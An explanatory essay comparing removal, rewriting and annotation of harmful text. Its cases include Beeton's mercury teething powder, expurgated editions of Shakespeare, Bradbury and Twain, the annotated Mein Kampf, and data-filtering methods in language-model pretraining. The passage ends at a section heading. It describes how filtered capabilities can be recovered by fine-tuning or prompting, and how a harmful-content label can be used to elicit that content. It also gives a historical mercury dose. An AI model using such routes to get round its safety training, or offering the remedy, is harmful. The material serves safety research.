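# Removing, Rewriting or Annotating Harmful Material: What Readers and Language Models Learn from Each

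## What is the difference between removing, rewriting and annotating?

Almost any large body of text contains harmful material, such as slurs in novels, dangerous remedies in household manuals, private addresses on old web pages, or laboratory methods that a poisoner could use. Whoever prepares such text for a learner has to decide what to do about it. Publishers, archivists, librarians and teachers have long argued over that decision for human readers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face it too, because a model gets most of its abilities from the text its developers train it on.

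*Removal* leaves the harmful material out of what the learner receives. When the text is training data, developers usually call this filtering. *Rewriting* replaces the harmful wording or framing with other text on the same subject. *Annotation* keeps the original words and adds a label, warning or commentary.

Real cases often mix removing, rewriting and annotating. An editor who cuts a paragraph and prints "passage omitted" removes the words but marks the gap, so a curious reader can look for what is missing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did something similar with training text by replacing medical words with a special placeholder. A publisher who sells a revised edition alongside the old one has rewritten the book only for the buyers who choose the new edition. When Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had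 a language model turn harmful web pages into educational ones, they instructed it to put disclaimers before sensitive ideas, so their rewriting was partly annotation. In such cases, the words each learner ends up with matter more than the name of the method.

### A teething remedy in three versions

Isabella Beeton's *The Book of Household Management* (London, 1861) is a convenient test case because few people today would follow its medical advice. It sold over 60,000 copies in its first year and about two million by 1868. Its advice on infants, reproduced in the blog post *Miscellany 14* (2017), treats teething as a cause of convulsions. It tells parents to put the baby in a hot bath after a fit and says they may give a laxative powder an hour later. The recipe calls for six grains of "grey powder", along with scammony (a plant purgative), antimonial powder and sugar, divided into three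 doses for a one-year-old.

Grey powder is mercury mixed with chalk. *1457 Hydrargyrum Cum Creta*, an entry from an old drug handbook on Chest of Books, describes rubbing one ounce of mercury into two ounces of chalk until no globules show, and recommends the result as "particularly adapted for children". The powder is one-third mercury by weight, so each of Beeton's doses contained about 43 milligrams of mercury.

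Commercial teething powders contained calomel, a different mercury compound. An analysis in *Teething Syrups and Powders* (1870) found that one English brand was 42% calomel. Infants who took such powders sometimes developed pink disease, with reddened hands and feet, sweating and a racing heart. According to the review *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation*, the illness linked to the powders ended only when manufacturers removed the mercury. *Infant soothing powders*, in Australian Pharmacist, reports that John Steedman and Company did not announce this change until 1953.

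Suppose an editor now prepares Beeton's chapter for a learner who has no other source on the subject.

In the *removed* version, the paragraph with the recipe is gone. The learner does not know that anyone gave mercury to babies or that mercury harms them. The editor was looking for mercury, so other treatments remain on the page, including rubbing the child's spine with brandy and giving the child weak brandy and water by the teaspoon. The learner would offer these if asked what to do after a fit. One person with the recipe could teach the learner the mercury remedy, and the learner would have no stored objection to it.

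An editor could *rewrite* the passage in two ways. The editor might replace the powder with barley-water without saying so, which makes the advice harmless but leaves the learner with the false belief that Victorian parents treated convulsions with barley-water. Or the editor might write that parents once gave powders containing mercury, that mercury poisons infants, and that a baby who has a fit needs a doctor. A learner with that text knows the danger but not the ingredients or the dose. Somebody could still supply those, but the learner would already have a reason to refuse.

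In the *annotated* version, the recipe stays, with a note beside it. Craig Thornber's web page *Extract from Mrs. Beeton's Book of Household Management* comes close to this. It reprints another of Beeton's chapters, which prescribes calomel and a mercury pill, and follows it with a glossary that explains the old drug names and ends, "Lead, mercury and antimony compounds are toxic." A learner with such a text knows the remedy, the dose and the danger, so nobody needs to reteach the remedy. The learner's advice depends entirely on whether the note influences it more than the recipe does.

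One advantage of annotation is that a later editor can correct it. In March 1955 the Minister of Health, Iain Macleod, told the House of Commons that the link between mercury and pink disease "has not been clearly established", and that most children given mercury showed no sign of the illness. He added that death certificates for 1952 and 1953 named pink disease as the cause for 64 children under five, and mercury poisoning for four (Hansard, 1955). An editor who trusted official advice that year would have written a weak note or a hesitant rewrite. A later editor with the annotated copy could simply strengthen the note, but one with only the rewrite would first have to find the original.

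### How a language model learns

A person learning from Beeton already has common sense and has probably heard older relatives' opinions too. A language model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training, adjusts them to useful values by having the model predict text.

The procedure is simple to describe. Software cuts every text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that really does come next and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Say the text reads "grey powder" and the model, having seen "grey", gives "powder" a probability of 0.01. The loss at that position is about 4.6. If training later raises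 the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Over a whole training set the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $D$ is the set of texts, $x$ is one text, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps that lower $L$. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the same sum without the minus sign and maximise it. No term in it depends on whether a text is true or kind. A recipe for poisoning a baby counts exactly as much, token for token, as a recipe for custard.

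Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, behave well and refuse some requests, typically by training on example dialogues and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that post-training draws them out in a form people can use. Maini and colleagues similarly write that "alignment is not unlearning". If that is right, a model that learned Beeton's recipe in pretraining retains it even after learning in post-training not to recommend it.

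*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters are public, can use it too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, less than a thousandth as much. They say that even this much fine-tuning would require little computing power, but they expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get.

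### What each strategy does to the loss

Call the harmful texts $H$. Removal deletes their terms from the sum:

$$L_{\text{removal}} = -\sum_{x \in D \setminus H}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Korbak and colleagues removed documents by scoring each one automatically and setting its contribution to zero if its average score fell below a threshold. A removed document has no effect on the parameters. Developers normally train for a fixed number of tokens, so they have to replace the removed text. Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues used, in part, scientific texts that had passed their filter. If a filter catches one reprint of Beeton but misses another, the model still trains on the remedy.

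Rewriting keeps a term for each harmful text but changes what the model has to predict. If $r(x)$ is the rewritten version of $x$, then

$$L_{\text{rewriting}} = L_{\text{removal}} - \sum_{x \in H}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(r(x)_t \mid r(x)_{<t}\big)$$

With a rewrite, what the model learns depends on $r$. The barley-water rewrite trains the model to predict a falsehood about 1861. The rewrite that explains the danger raises the probability of "poisons" after "mercury" and teaches the model that the powders contained mercury.

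Annotation puts a label $c$ in front of the text and leaves the text alone:

$$L_{\text{annotation}} = L_{\text{removal}} - \sum_{x \in H} \Big[ \log p_\theta(c) + \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) \Big]$$

Annotating leaves every harmful token in place for the model to predict, but adds a label to the context it predicts from. In the scheme that Korbak and colleagues call conditional training, each sentence or line carries a marker for good or bad, and the developer prompts the trained model with the good marker. The developer hopes the model will associate a harmful recipe with the bad marker and not produce it after the good one. But training has raised the probability of the recipe after the bad marker, much as ordinary training raises the probability of the recipe alone, so anyone who can supply the bad marker can use it to ask for the recipe. How closely a model's output follows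 such labels, including the harmfulness tags that Maini and colleagues insert, has to be tested by experiment.

A written note such as Thornber's comes after the remedies. The model predicts text only from what comes before it, so the note cannot help it predict the remedies. But the model does learn to predict the note from the remedies, so it may learn to add a warning after giving them.

*Loss masking*, which Rathi and Radford tested alongside their placeholder, falls between removing the text and leaving it as it was. The harmful tokens stay in the text, but their terms are left out of the training loss. The model is never trained to predict "grey powder", yet it still processes those words when it predicts the harmless sentence that follows. This keeps the passage coherent, but Rathi and Radford point out that the model may still form some internal representation of the masked words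 from their context. The placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

### Knowledge, refusal and recovery

The teething example raised three questions about each version, and experimenters ask close relatives of them about models.

*Knowledge* is what the model can state or use correctly. Researchers mostly measure it with exam questions, usually about a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep their models from learning medicine (the *forget domain*) while preserving knowledge of biology and other subjects (the *retain domain*). O'Brien and colleagues tested *proxy knowledge*, which is knowledge of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They used four-option questions, on which random guessing scores 25%.

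*Refusal* is whether the model turns down a harmful request. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Refusal does not always reflect what a model knows. A model that never encountered grey powder in training may still agree to prescribe something for a convulsing baby and make up the contents. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on whether the grader is scoring willingness or usable content.

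*Recovery* is the return of an ability that the developer removed. An attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material, or a user can paste the material into the prompt. Recovery through fine-tuning is measured by the number of training steps or tokens it takes. Prompting changes no parameters and may take only one paragraph of text. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

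These measures can affect a model's knowledge or its *propensities*, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Knowing how much mercury went into Beeton's powder is knowledge. Recommending the powder to a worried parent is a propensity, and so are insulting people and refusing requests. A good medical historian has the knowledge without the propensity to recommend the powder. Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful web pages into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. These dialogues seem aimed mainly at propensity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses knowledge far better than it suppresses propensities, a hypothesis that bears on whether a model must know about harm to refuse it.

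### Whom the strategies protect

An editor who softens an insult in a novel is usually thinking of the reader. The corresponding experiment on models is Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test, which counts rude or threatening output that a user might have to read. Their test on personal data instead concerns the people whose email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers appear in the training text. A warning can help a reader who might take offence, but a label does less for someone whose phone number is in the data, since the model still trains on the digits.

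The work on biological weapons is meant to protect third parties, who neither read the text nor appear in it. With an open-weight model, the danger comes from a user who wants the information and will ignore any warning. Beeton's powder is partly a third-party case too, since the parent reads the book and the baby swallows the mercury. But the parent doesn't want to harm the baby, so a note beside the recipe can work if the parent reads it before mixing the dose.

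## What happens when a publisher changes the words of a book?

For more than two centuries, publishers have altered books to protect readers. This is usually called *expurgation*, which means cutting or changing passages of a published work because someone thinks them offensive or harmful. The Bowdlers advertised their changes to Shakespeare, while Ballantine Books changed Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* without telling anyone. In 2011 the scholar Alan Gribben altered Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and explained why in an introduction.

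### The Family Shakespeare

When Harriet Bowdler and her brother Thomas were children, their father often read Shakespeare aloud to the family. He skipped or altered the improper lines, and his listeners enjoyed the plays "without reason to suspect that any parts of the plays had been omitted". The children later found out, and decided to do the same in print for families whose fathers could not edit the plays while reading aloud.

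*The Family Shakespeare* first appeared in 1807, anonymously, with twenty plays in four volumes. Harriet did most of the work and cut about a tenth of the text. In the preface she promised to remove whatever might offend "the religious and virtuous mind". She cut sexual jokes and lines too Catholic for a Protestant household, and dropped some scenes because she found them dull. Thomas took over for the 1818 edition, which had thirty-six plays in ten volumes, and restored the scenes she had found dull.

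Thomas promised on his title page that "nothing is added to the original text" and that he had only left out words unfit for reading aloud in a family. But he did add words. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Mercutio gives the time as "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon". Bowdler removed "bawdy" and changed "prick" to "point". In *Othello*, Iago announces that Desdemona and the Moor are "making the beast with two backs", which Bowdler changed to "are now together".

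Simply cutting words could mislead readers too. In *Hamlet*, Ophelia says "You are merry, my lord" after Hamlet makes several crude jokes about lying in her lap. Bowdler cut the jokes and kept her reply, so she seems to be answering a mild compliment. Readers who knew only this version would think Hamlet was more polite than he is in Shakespeare's play.

Bowdler admitted in his preface to *Othello* that he could not remove the adultery without "destroying the tragedy", and he advised families who still found the play improper to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet".

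Few people noticed the first edition, but in 1821 and 1822 two leading journals quarrelled over the second. *Blackwood's Magazine* called it "prudery in pasteboard", while the *Edinburgh Review* thought it saved readers from embarrassment. The quarrel helped sales, and new editions came out every few years into the 1880s. By 1900 almost fifty expurgated Shakespeares were on the market. Complete editions stayed on sale throughout, so readers could still find Mercutio's joke. The poet Swinburne, whose own verse had scandalised people, praised Bowdler in 1894 for making it possible to give Shakespeare to "intelligent and imaginative children". Richard Whiteing, writing in *The English Review* in 1916, found the cuts inconsistent and argued that children should learn to face the facts of life.

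### The school edition of Fahrenheit 451

Ray Bradbury's 1953 novel *Fahrenheit 451* is about firemen who burn books. In January 1967 his publisher, Ballantine, issued a high school edition under an imprint called Bal-Hi. Barrett (2011), in a bibliography also titled *Fahrenheit 451*, reports that comparisons with earlier printings found about 100 words and phrases deleted or replaced in the 50,000-word text. Most were mild oaths such as "damn shame" and "thank God". Where the fire chief talks of minorities "with their navels to be kept clean", the school editors changed the navels to ears, which made the remark nonsensical. They removed "navel" but kept "Caesarian", and in one sentence they cut "to hell with it" but left "your sex and heroin". Bradbury put the number of affected sections at 75, which is consistent with Barrett's figure if some sections had more than one change.

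Ballantine told Bradbury that it was starting a school imprint, according to Barrett, but then altered his text without involving him. So University of Illinois Press' *Bradbury and “dangerous” books* is right that he did not hear of the changes from his publisher. The school edition opened with a "Note to Teachers and Parents", yet Barrett describes the changes as silent. The front cover had the word "ORIGINAL", a trade term for a book that was not a reprint. At 50 cents, the school edition was ten cents cheaper than the ordinary paperback, which gave schools a reason to choose it regardless of their views on swearing.

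For nine years Ballantine sold the full text alongside the altered one. In the spring of 1976 it accidentally printed the ordinary paperback from the school version, and it kept doing so until 1979, when it reset the whole book and restored the full text. Barrett lists ordinary printings with the full text from 1974 and 1975, so Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools* (2022) cannot be right that Ballantine published only the school version from 1973. Ballantine last printed the school edition in 1973.

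Students and teachers at two high schools discovered the accident when they noticed that their classroom copies differed from older ones, and wrote to Bradbury. He replied with a furious Coda to the 1979 edition, in which he blamed "cubby-hole editors" who were "fearful of contaminating the young" and announced that the book would return "with all the damns and hells back in place". The Cato Institute's *Censoring Ray Bradbury* reprints the Coda in full.

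### The NewSouth Huckleberry Finn

Gribben taught English at Auburn University at Montgomery, in Alabama, and had spent his career on Twain. His edition, from the local press NewSouth Books, put *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* in one volume and replaced the n-word with "slave". The slur appears 219 times in *Huckleberry Finn*, counting the table of contents, according to Publishers Weekly's *Upcoming NewSouth Huck Finn Eliminates the N Word* (2011), and four times in *Tom Sawyer*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Huck Finn*. Publishers Weekly also reported that "Injun" would become "slave", but in the finished book it became "Indian", as Visual Thesaurus' *Language Lounge* points out. In *Take it from the old stage manager*, Sutton reproduces his 1984 column about an earlier attempt to clean up *Huckleberry Finn*.

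Gribben disclosed the change openly. He began his introduction, which a blog reposted as *An excerpt from the editor's introduction* (2011), by telling readers that the edition "departs from standard reprintings in significant ways". He explained that "slave" was the closest word in meaning to the slur, and conceded that the text lost some of its "caustic sting". Shoppers could learn from Barnes & Noble's description, *Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, about the change and that dozens of other editions kept the slur. Gribben (2023), in *textual purists would rather the book not be read at all*, points out that an Original Text Edition was later sold alongside the altered one.

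He got the idea while giving talks at Alabama libraries. Local teachers sought him out and told him they would love to teach both novels but felt they no longer could. Some said their school districts prohibited even *Tom Sawyer*, he wrote in Publishers Weekly's *Trouble on the Raft* (2011).

The reaction was mostly hostile. Thomas Wortham, a Twain scholar at UCLA, compared Gribben to Bowdler and told Publishers Weekly that such an edition would not push children to ask why a boy like Huck would use "such reprehensible language". Reidy (2011), in *Restrospective censorship, Mark Twain and the "n" word*, called it "beyond bizarre", although he admitted he would not like to read the word aloud to schoolchildren either. In the University of Virginia's *What's new about Mark Twain's "Adventures of Huckleberry Finn"?*, Stephen Railton argues that the novel's portrayal of African Americans is a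 problem whatever words Twain used. Near the end, Tom and Huck stage an elaborate escape for Jim, who is already free, and Twain plays it as a burlesque.

### Do altered books find readers that the originals would lose?

Gribben's defence depends on the claims that schools drop the original and that they will teach the altered book instead. He had some evidence for the first claim. Besides the Alabama teachers, he heard from professors of English, whose letters he describes in *Remarks about using the n-word in the classroom* (2023). They admitted that they had taken the novel off their reading lists because explaining the slur used up too much class time. These letters are a biased sample, since a professor who was happily teaching the original had less reason to write. There is much less evidence for the second claim. NewSouth planned a first printing of 7,500 copies, but that figure was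 only the publisher's guess about demand. The Book Haven's *Teaching Huck Finn* (2011) noted that educators were interested when the general public was not, but that was two weeks into the controversy, before the hardcover had come out.

The sales evidence for the Bowdlers' approach is stronger, since families bought expurgated Shakespeares for most of a century. But some of those families would presumably have bought a complete edition if it had been the only choice, and skipped passages themselves.

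*Fahrenheit 451* comes closest to a test of whether a novel needs cuts to stay in schools, because after 1979 schools could teach it only in the original text. They kept teaching it, and Barrett describes the book as a staple of American secondary education, selling nearly a quarter of a million copies a year. Reason reports that when parents in Conroe, Texas, objected to its language in 2006, the school board voted to keep teaching it. The cuts may have won over some school boards in 1967, when "hell" and "damn" gave more offence, but the book did not need them in the long run.

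That result probably does not carry over to *Huckleberry Finn*, because the slur insults some of the children who have to listen to it, while "damn" is not aimed at anyone in the classroom. Gribben recalled that one of his daughter's best friends, an African-American girl, "loathed the book, could barely read it". A pupil in her position may learn very little from the historical evidence that critics want to preserve.

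### What readers lose

The critics are still right that something is lost. Barrett argues that the oaths in *Fahrenheit 451* show the hero's anger growing, and that without them his rebellion is less motivated. In Twain's most famous use of the slur, Huck invents a steamboat accident and tells Aunt Sally that it hurt nobody but killed a black man. "Well, it's lucky," she answers, "because sometimes people do get hurt." Replacing the slur with "slave" leaves the exchange just as horrible. This supports Gribben, who, when accused of removing the racism, replied that it is hard to open the book anywhere without meeting slavery and the attitudes of the 1840s.

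But the new word changes the meaning. "Slave" refers to a person's legal position, while white people in the novel also use the slur for free people. In chapter 6, Huck's father rages about a free black professor from Ohio who is allowed to vote there. If Gribben's rule were applied strictly, the text would call this man a "free slave". A pupil who skips the introduction may also believe that boys in Missouri said "slave" rather than the slur, which is the same sort of mistake as believing that Victorians treated convulsions with barley-water.

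A reader who knows the rule still can't fully restore the original wording, because Twain also used "slave" in the novel himself, as when Tom shouts that Jim "ain't no slave". In the NewSouth text, Twain's own uses are identical to Gribben's substitutions, and a reader needs another edition to tell them apart.

### Silent and declared changes

Some people, including Bradbury, object to any alteration, even when they are told about it. In his Coda, he describes a publisher who wanted to reprint his story "The Fog Horn" in a school reader without the phrases "God-Light" and "in the Presence". He knew about the cuts in advance and refused anyway. Part of his complaint was about consent, and telling readers about a change does not mean the author agreed to it. Shakespeare and Twain could not refuse changes to their work because they were dead.

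Other people object specifically to publishers changing books without telling readers. The Horn Book's *Presto, change-o* includes a recollection of a dispute between a librarians' committee and Scholastic, which asked authors to remove obscenities from their books before it reprinted them for its school book clubs. Scholastic wanted to leave the changes unacknowledged in the paperbacks and to advertise the altered books as selections from the librarians' list of best books for young adults, although the librarians had chosen the originals. The committee rejected both proposals.

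Their second complaint points to a harm caused by the silence itself. Readers credit or blame an author for a text the author did not write. A pupil who found the hero of the school *Fahrenheit 451* oddly mild would have assumed Bradbury wrote him that way. Even experts can be wrong about which version they are reading. Barrett retells the story of the critic F. R. Leavis, who saw signs of the mature writer in Henry James's first novel while quoting from a version that James had completely rewritten late in his career. Silence also makes accidents harder to catch. If the Bal-Hi pages had carried a notice of the changes, someone at Ballantine might have spotted the mistake in 1976, before high-school students did.

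Visible cuts have a different effect. In 1992, eighth-graders in Irvine, California, received copies of *Fahrenheit 451* with scores of words blacked out. Their teacher said an earlier class had crossed out the profanity at her request. *Damn! Eighth-Graders Get Burning Example Of Censorship* (The Seattle Times, 1992) reported that several pupils went to great trouble to read the words under the ink, and that one who found an unmarked copy refused to cross anything out. The ink made the pupils curious about words they heard every day, but none of them mistook the censored text for what Bradbury wrote. The school stopped using the books after parents objected and a newspaper called.

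Bowdler and Gribben were more open about their changes than an editor who cuts silently, but less open than one who blacks words out. Each told buyers what kind of change he had made, Bowdler on his title page and Gribben in his introduction, and a buyer who disliked it could choose another edition. A pupil with a photocopied chapter gets the altered words without the explanation. An editor could prevent this by putting a note at every change, but a note that gave the original word would restore what the editor had removed. It would then be simpler to leave the text alone and annotate it, as a team of historians did with *Mein Kampf*.

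## Can notes make a dangerous book safer to read?

Adolf Hitler wrote much of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* in Landsberg prison in 1924, after his failed coup in Munich, and finished the second in 1926. The book mixes autobiography, party history and political programme, and explains history as a struggle between races. German publishers issued about 12.5 million copies before 1945 and none legally for the next seventy years. In January 2016 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich republished the whole text, surrounded by more than 3,500 notes. Its historians thought readers would be better off with the notes than with the text alone.

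### Bavaria's ban

After the war the American occupation authorities handed the rights of Hitler's publisher to the state of Bavaria, which used them to block every new German edition of *Mein Kampf*. *Mein Kampf in der historisch-politischen Bildung*, a booklet for teachers (Baumgärtner 2016), describes a late example. The British publisher Peter McGee wanted to enclose extracts with his reprints of Nazi-era newspapers, but dropped the plan after losing in court in March 2012. Bavaria also refused to allow a scholarly edition, which the Munich institute had long wanted to produce.

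Copyright only stopped new printings. Germans could still own and sell old copies, and in 1979 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a man who had offered one for sale. The judges reasoned that a book older than the Federal Republic could not have been directed against its constitution. The institute's deputy director, Magnus Brechtken, points out in JNS's *Is ‘Mein Kampf’ a learning tool, or too offensive and dangerous* that the English translation had been in print since the 1930s. Later the German text was easy to find on the internet. By then the ban was mainly keeping out an annotated version, since Germans could already read the book without notes.

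The copyright on *Mein Kampf* was due to expire at the end of 2015, seventy years after Hitler's death. In 2012 Bavaria promised half a million euros for an annotated edition, but two years later it withdrew its support. According to *‘Jews’: See ‘Poison Gas’* (Benz, 2017), Charlotte Knobloch, the head of Munich's Jewish community, persuaded the minister-president, Horst Seehofer, to change his mind during a trip to Israel. Seehofer himself said, as reported in The Local, that he could not ask the country's highest court to ban a neo-Nazi party and also put the Bavarian coat of arms on the book. The institute continued work on the edition anyway.

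In June 2014 the justice ministers of the German states agreed to keep preventing unannotated editions after the copyright expired. Prosecutors would have to use the law against incitement to hatred, which exempts research, teaching and civic education. Whether an edition was legal could therefore depend on its notes. About six months after the institute's edition appeared, a far-right publishing house in Leipzig tried to sell the text without notes. The courts punished those responsible, according to a lecture titled *Mein Kampf* by Plöckinger (2019), one of the edition's four editors.

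### How the page works

The edition fills two grey volumes and 1,948 pages. Hitler's text appears only on the right-hand pages, in slightly bolder type, and keeps the page breaks of the first edition. Small changes between printings appear in the margin. The notes take up the left-hand page and often continue beside and below Hitler's text on the right.

Editors usually put notes at the foot of the page or the back of the book. Plöckinger explains that the team placed its comments level with Hitler's text so that they would not look subordinate to him. A colleague called the result "Hitler Umzingelung", the encirclement of Hitler, though Plöckinger disliked the military metaphor. Wirsching (2017), the institute's director, goes further, arguing in *Hitler, Mein Kampf* that readers cannot take in a single page of Hitler without being aware of the commentary. But readers can be aware of a note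 without reading it, and they can choose to look only at the right-hand pages.

Baumgärtner reprints a double page from the chapter on the First World War, with notes 39 to 44. In it Hitler, an Austrian living in Munich, writes that he petitioned King Ludwig III on 3 August 1914 for permission to join a Bavarian regiment. He says that the king's office replied a day later, that he opened the reply with trembling hands, and that he was in uniform within days.

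In note 41 the editors give four reasons to doubt Hitler's account of his petition to enlist. The king's office had no power to accept foreign volunteers; only the war ministry did. Officials were very unlikely to have processed a petition and delivered an answer in one day as war broke out. No trace of the petition survives, although the Bavarian war archive was already looking for it in 1924. And Hitler did not reach his first unit until 16 August, nearly two weeks after he had supposedly received permission. The editors think he probably just reported to the nearest unit, which accepted him. They admit they do not know whether anyone there overlooked his citizenship, and they list their sources.

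Note 39 deals with Hitler's statement that he left Austria mainly for political reasons. The editors point out that he moved to Munich in May 1913, a month after he turned 24, the age at which he could first draw his inheritance from his father. Historians still dispute whether he was also avoiding military service. Note 43 quotes letters from Rudolf Hess, Hitler's fellow prisoner in Landsberg. Hess heard Hitler imitating shells and machine guns as he went over his war memories, and reported that Hitler was moved to tears when reading out his account of his first battle.

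Without the notes, a reader sees only Hitler's account of himself as a young patriot whose wish was granted overnight by a king's office. The notes show that he embellished the story and how historians can tell. Cutting the paragraph would have hidden the lie, and silently correcting the facts would have made Hitler look honest.

### Where no archive can help

Hartmann, who led the project, lists ten kinds of note in *Statement Dr. Christian Hartmann*, and he and Plöckinger put the total at about 3,700 notes. The most straightforward kind corrects a false date or an invented petition. But much of *Mein Kampf* consists of claims that no document can refute, such as the claim that races are fighting an eternal war. For such claims, the editors often trace the idea to its source.

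Their note on "Aryan" is a good example. The word began as a name for peoples of Persia and northern India. In the late eighteenth century the British scholar William Jones noticed that Sanskrit was related to Greek, Latin, Gothic and Celtic. Later scholars wrongly concluded that people with related languages must belong to a related race, and some moved the origin of this race to Scandinavia or northern Germany. By the time Hitler wrote, even the race theorist Hans Günther was advising against the phrase "Aryan race". Otto Dickel, a nationalist rival whose book Hitler had read, had insisted in 1921 that the word applied only to Indians and Persians. The note shows that Hitler built his system on a word whose use people in his own camp had already disputed, though this does not prove that racism is false.

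Other notes connect Hitler's ideas to what his government did after 1933. In the second volume, he promises every honest worker a decent living and smaller differences in pay. The editors reply in note 179 that his government froze wages in 1933 at the low level of the Depression. Weekly pay approached its earlier level only during the war, and only because people worked much longer hours.

In the most notorious passage, Hitler writes that the deaths of German soldiers would not have been in vain if "twelve or fifteen thousand" Jews had been put under poison gas during the First World War. Benz praises the note on this passage, in which the editors explain that the Nazis had no plan to exterminate the Jews in the mid-1920s, that after 1933 they first aimed at exclusion and expulsion, and that the intention to commit genocide developed gradually after the invasion of Poland. The editors then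 set out the stages of the murder and the number of victims. The note is useful even to readers who already hate the book, because they might easily take the passage as proof that the genocide was already planned.

### The case for a counter-text

The Institute for Contemporary History's page *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition* describes the edition's commentary as a "counter-text" to the propaganda already in circulation. Hartmann calls it an edition with a standpoint. He thinks the passages of open hatred are less dangerous than Hitler's mixture of facts, half-truths and lies, which readers cannot always separate without help.

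Wirsching calls it naive to think that politically aware readers need no commentary. His example is Hitler's claim that he was constantly hungry during five years in Vienna. Hitler had an orphan's pension and family money, enough to live on without regular work. His money did run low in 1909, and he ended up in soup kitchens and homeless shelters. The claim is harder to see through because it is partly true, and a reader can be politically aware without knowing about the pension.

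The institute had also tried publishing Hitler without notes. The first source it ever published, in 1951, was a collection of his table talk, which the historian Gerhard Ritter edited without a commentary. Hannah Arendt objected in a review that Hitler could now speak "freely and without contradiction, just as when he was alive". Ritter had to leave the institute's advisory board, according to Bahners (2017), in *An Unnecessary Undertaking?*

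### Does the edition honour Hitler?

In May 2017 the German Historical Institute London published essays for and against the edition in its *Bulletin*. Umbach's essay, *Mein Kampf* (2017), is largely favourable, but she thinks the elegant linen volumes look and feel like an edition of a canonical text, even the Bible. She also reports a sharper criticism from Raphael Gross, then director of an institute for Jewish history in Leipzig, who thought the monumental format repeated the pathos of Hitler's rhetoric and so undermined the editors' attempt to keep their distance.

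The literary scholar Jeremy Adler, whose father had been a prisoner in Auschwitz, rejected the project altogether. According to Bahners's summary, Adler argued in a newspaper article the day before publication that a scholarly edition by definition serves the author's intentions, so nobody can properly edit a book in order to reject it. He was also offended that the editors had borrowed a layout developed for the Talmud.

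At the press conference the editors' side complained that Adler had not seen the book. Bahners rightly calls this beside the point, since Adler objected to any edition of *Mein Kampf*, however good its notes. Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw gave a better answer when he said that historians constantly edit the writings of dictators, including Stalin and Mussolini. Plöckinger later conceded that the edition resembles biblical commentary but still defended its layout. He disagrees with much of Adler's criticism but recommends reading it alongside the edition.

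Umbach herself thinks the edition looks odd for good reasons. The notes show how much Hitler took from other people, including mainstream conservatives and occasionally liberals and socialists. His account of quarrelling with his father, for instance, follows Richard Wagner's autobiographical writings. Documenting that much borrowing takes a lot of space. A slim paperback with a few footnotes would have looked less like scripture, but it would have left most of Hitler's claims unanswered.

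### Too much contradiction?

Bahners, a historian and journalist at the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, accepts that editors should correct a dictator's lies about his own life, but he objects that these editors contradict Hitler constantly, even where a statement is obviously ideology. The editors concede in their introduction that such a commentary may "seem unusual", but they defend it by arguing that *Mein Kampf* has not yet become a purely historical object.

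They also disagreed about how much to explain. Plöckinger argued that notes should give readers direction without guiding them through every sentence. He reported that a French team was preparing introductions of about twenty pages for each chapter, and that a Dutch edition explained almost nothing.

Bahners also doubts that notes can do what the institute expects. He observes that the editors treat the book as too dangerous to circulate alone, yet assume that annotations can make it harmless "at a stroke". He is right that this is a lot to expect of a note. A note can supply a missing fact, but a lack of facts isn't the problem with a reader who enjoys the hatred. The notes also have to stay attached to the text. The editors worried about this when they discussed an online version, and Plöckinger said they wanted to make it nearly impossible to extract Hitler's words without the annotations.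 The institute put a free, searchable edition online in July 2022, but the text without notes is still available elsewhere.

### Who is it for?

Benz, a historian of antisemitism who once worked at the institute, doubts that the edition will reach anyone who needs it. He thinks the radical right is unlikely to buy a critical commentary, and that *Mein Kampf* plays only a minor part in its propaganda. General readers can learn nearly as much from a biography of Hitler, with less effort. When Benz looked for the poison gas passage, he followed the index from "poison gas" to the First World War and then to "chemical weapons" without success, and finally found it under "Jews". He also considers some notes unnecessary, such as one that explains an old-fashioned word for "made wise by experience".

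Hartmann replied to such doubts in a Goethe-Institut interview, *Much was already mapped out*, where he called the work an edition "not for specialists, but for everyone". He was delighted when readers wrote in about small errors, because he thought anyone who notices a missing comma on page 1712 must really have read the book, but such readers are not typical. The public wanted one book for scholars, schools and everyone else, and Plöckinger, more candid than Hartmann, says the team never found out how to write it. When experts complained that the notes explained too much, including that white and blue are the colours of Bavaria, he answered that a reader in Paris might not know.

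### Jewish leaders against any republication

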